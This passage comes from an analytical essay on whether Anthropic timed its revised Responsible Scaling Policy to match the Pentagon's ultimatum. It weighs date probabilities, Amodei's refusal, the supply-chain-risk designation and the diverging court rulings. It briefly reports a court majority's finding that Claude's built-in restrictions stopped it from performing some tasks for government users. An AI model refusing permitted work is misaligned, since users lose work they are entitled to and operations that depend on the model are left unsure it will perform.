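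A release on a random weekday would therefore have had a 5 in 20 chance (25%) of falling on a day with major news. A looser count would add 12 February, when Amodei discussed the subject with The New York Times, and 25 February, when other outlets followed up Albergotti's story from the previous night about the missile exchange. That would raise the chance to 7 in 20 (35%).

The chance of publishing on the day of the ultimatum was only 1 in 20, or 5%, but people singled out 24 February after they knew what had happened on it. Anthropic would have faced the same suspicion if it had published on the 27th, hours before the deadline. The 25% figure is therefore a better guide to how often chance would produce some suspicious overlap.

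Both probabilities depend on which dates are counted. Most of the news came late in the month, so the chances double to 50% and 10% if the policy could not have been ready before 16 February. If Anthropic would have accepted any of the 64 weekdays from January to March, the chance of matching the date of the ultimatum falls to about 1.6%. Companies also do not pick days at random. If Anthropic and Hegseth both avoided Mondays and Fridays for important business, February had 12 suitable days and the chance of a match was about 8%.

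The probability that the timing was planned depends on how likely a plan was in the first place, as well as on these figures. A 5% chance of the overlap happening by accident therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that somebody planned it. Suppose someone thought, before learning the dates, that there was a 1% chance that Anthropic would time the release for the day of the meeting. Such a plan would make the shared date certain, while accident gives it a 5% chance, so the date is 20 times as likely under the plan. The 1% then rises to about 17%. Someone who started at 10% would end up at about 69%.

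If the suspected plan was only to publish on some day with major news, an overlap is four times as likely under the plan as by accident, which raises the same starting probabilities to about 4% and 31%. People can therefore agree on every date in the table and still disagree about whether anyone planned the overlap, because the dates don't determine which starting probability is right.

The calculation doesn't establish motive either. Anthropic would have released the policy on 24 February whether it planned to bury the news, planned to soften it or wanted to please Hegseth. It would also have done so if the timing was an accident that someone at the company noticed on Monday and decided to leave alone.

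## What happened after the deadline, and what the court records add

On 26 February, a day before the deadline, Amodei published a statement refusing Hegseth's demand. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes from it in her order of 27 August. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that current technology can't do some things safely. He said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

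The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic was not giving in that week. Anthropic kept exactly what Hegseth had told it to give up. It later estimated that the full penalties would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anyone who sees RSP 3.0 as a first surrender has to explain why Anthropic didn't make a second one two days later, when the pressure was greater.

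But the refusal does not rule out a link between the policy change and the dispute. A company under threat may concede something it values less to protect something it values more. Anthropic had already done this in the negotiations, when it agreed to drop all but two of its limits on military use. Dropping the pause pledge could have been another such concession, although the Pentagon had not asked for it.

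Amodei had been defending the same two restrictions in emails since December, so on Monday his colleagues could have predicted his refusal with some confidence. This weakens the objection that a publicist could not have foreseen the refusal and chosen the release date to soften the news. It makes such a plan more feasible, but it isn't evidence that anyone had one.

### The penalties and the continuing talks

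At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

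Lin reproduces both posts. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to force the military to obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth also attacked the terms of service and said his position had "never wavered". Neither man mentioned the RSP.

Hegseth did attack the outlook behind the Responsible Scaling Policy, accusing Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism", a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and many of whose members worry about catastrophes caused by AI. But he gave no sign of having noticed that Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge three days earlier, even if the company did so to look more acceptable to him.

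The paperwork came after the announcement. On Monday 2 March, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memorandum on the risks of using Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. According to Lin, the memorandum contains the government's entire rationale. She also found that the department's rules called for a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

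Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin concluded that the government had been bargaining with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public. She thought it plausible that the Pentagon would have quietly agreed to a deal once it had made its point.

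Parts of the government soon became friendlier. On 7 April Anthropic announced a program to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and gave government partners access. Ten days later Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" discussions with senior White House officials about working together. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying the model. RSP 3.0 had already been public for six weeks by 7 April, so it looks as if Anthropic regained some favor by having a model the government wanted, not by relaxing its safety policy.

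### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California case went to Lin.

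Lin suspended the penalties before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

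| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | An older law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Other penalties under review | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
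| Notice to Anthropic | Unlawful, because it came too late | Lawful, because it came promptly afterwards |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Lin read the older law as aimed at hostile parties who secretly tamper with equipment, and a supplier that openly argues about its contract is not doing that. The 2018 law's definition refers to "any person" and includes attempts to "otherwise manipulate" how a product works, so an American company with good intentions fits it more easily.

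The judges also disagreed about the facts. The majority wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Defense News reports that Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Lin gave these worries little weight because Anthropic could not alter Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and had not objected to any operation.

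Katsas's worry is relevant to the concession theory because it concerns refusals by the model itself, which the Pentagon might have hoped to reduce by getting Anthropic to loosen its safety measures more generally. But RSP 3.0 left the existing protections against misuse in place, so a model that refused a request on 23 February would still have refused it on 25 February.

The courts applied different tests to the free-speech claim. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the penalties, so she required the government to show that it would have imposed them anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin was also judging much broader penalties, including Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorized that ban, and it went so far beyond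 the contract that it is hard to explain as a procurement decision.

### The same dates, read two ways

Both courts relied heavily on timing. The law professor Eugene Volokh quotes the majority's reasoning at length in *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026). Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only after the negotiations failed. Katsas concluded that the contract was the cause.

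Lin noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble. She found no discussion of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the government announced its penalties the day after Amodei's public statement. She concluded that the publicity caused the penalties.

Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the demand and criticized it publicly, so the timing of the penalty on the 27th doesn't show which of the two prompted it. The judges needed other evidence of motive, and they had some in Hegseth's explanation on X. Lin emphasized his complaints about arrogance and rhetoric, while Katsas emphasized the demand for "every lawful purpose" in the same post. People who connect RSP 3.0 with the ultimatum also rely on timing, but they have no statement by Amodei or anyone else at Anthropic that links the two.

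The rulings also bear on whether both events grew out of official hostility to AI regulation. The majority said the exclusion was "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation". Lin's finding of retaliation supports the theory only slightly, because the speech she thought the government had punished was mostly Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's position in the contract dispute, and only indirectly its campaign for AI laws.

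On 27 February, hours after the penalties, Amodei told employees in an internal memo that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. The Information, a technology news site, later published the memo. The memo shows what he believed that day, but he was guessing at the government's motives, and he was explaining the penalties, not the rewriting of the RSP.

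Both rulings are also limited as evidence here because the courts were deciding why the government punished Anthropic after 26 February. They did not have to decide why Hegseth issued his ultimatum on the 24th, or whether he would have issued it to a company with better political connections in Washington.

In a filing during the lawsuit, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the "all lawful uses" term on 27 February would not have saved the company. If so, dropping the pause pledge could not have saved it either. But Hegseth had told Amodei that accepting the term would be enough, and Amodei's motives on 24 February depended on what he believed then.

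### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, she concluded that the 2018 law did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so she did not reach the question of free speech. (Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a risk, but this is apparently an error caused by a missing "not".) At the hearing on 19 May, she had already been critical of Hegseth's decision, while Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

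Henderson's dissent therefore does not support Lin's view of the government's motive. In April, when the court declined to suspend the designation, she and her two colleagues issued an order that named Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints that passage. The three judges agreed that the refusal had started the process but disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully act on that refusal.

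On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned other US companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

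Legal commentators have given the petition some support. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

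The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, even though Lin struck down the other designation. The full court could change that by rehearing the case, but a rehearing would probably reveal little about the RSP, since appeals judges normally work from the existing record.

### What the records contain about the RSP

Lin does not mention the RSP or its revision anywhere in her 59 pages, although she describes the meeting of 24 February in detail and explains how Anthropic limits the dangers of its models through training, automatic safeguards and the usage policy.

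The D.C. Circuit majority does not mention the RSP in its opening summary of the case or in its reasoning about free speech. Its timeline lists 24 February only as the day of the ultimatum. The majority comes closest to the RSP when it notes that Anthropic has prevented Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The RSP requires protections of this kind, but the judges cite them there as an example of restrictions built into the model and do not discuss the policy.

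Michael's memorandum is a more interesting place to look, because he wrote it six days after RSP 3.0 came out. In the passage that Lin quotes most fully, he gives four reasons why the risk from Anthropic had grown:

- it insisted on terms stricter than the law
- it wanted, in his view, a role in approving operations
- it used the negotiations for publicity and became hostile in the press
- its leaders questioned the use of Claude during an active operation

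None of them involves the RSP. If Amodei had offered the new policy as a concession, Michael would almost certainly have known. He might still have left it out, because he was arguing that Anthropic was hostile, and a friendly gesture would have weakened his argument.

Michael and Amodei had no such purpose when they wrote their emails to each other. None of the passages Lin and journalists have quoted is about the RSP. An offer made by telephone or at a meeting might not appear in the emails.

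If the new policy was a concession to the Pentagon, both sides could have used it in court. Anthropic wanted to show that it had bargained in good faith. The government ended up arguing mainly that it could not trust Anthropic, and it could have pointed out that the company had just abandoned one of its best-known promises. But judges leave out much of what lawyers file, so such an argument could appear in the briefs but in neither opinion.

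This silence is moderately good evidence against a concession, because a concession is only useful if the other side knows about it. It is very poor evidence about the release date, because the administrative record consists of the government's papers about its own decision. It would not include Anthropic's board minutes, release calendar or messages to TIME, even if those settled the question.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that RSP 3.0 was a concession, and that a real concession had a 50% chance of appearing in these documents. Finding nothing would lower their estimate from 10% to about 5%. Suppose they also thought there was a 10% chance that the date was chosen deliberately, but that such a plan, if real, had only a 2% chance of appearing in the documents. Finding nothing would lower that estimate only to about 9.8%.

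The lawsuits produced written declarations from two people who might know why Anthropic published the new RSP when it did. Jared Kaplan, who had explained the policy to TIME, described how the company trains Claude. Sarah Heck, who had gone to the Pentagon with Amodei that morning, described the meeting. The judges cite them on those subjects, and the lawyers in both cases had little reason to ask about the RSP.

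### The RSP after February

In one of its revisions of the RSP since February, Anthropic made explicit that it can still choose to pause. This is much weaker than the old pledge because it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

The wording is weak evidence against the concession theory. If Anthropic had dropped the pledge to escape Hegseth's penalties, the attempt had failed by 27 February, and Anthropic could have restored the pledge the next time it revised the policy. Instead, it left itself free to decide whether to pause. It might have done so simply to avoid the embarrassment of a second reversal, but one would also expect this if it had wanted to drop the obligation for its own reasons.

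Later testimony from staff is more useful for tracing the policy's history than for explaining its release date. Drake Thomas described the early drafts but did not explain why Anthropic released the finished version on that Tuesday.
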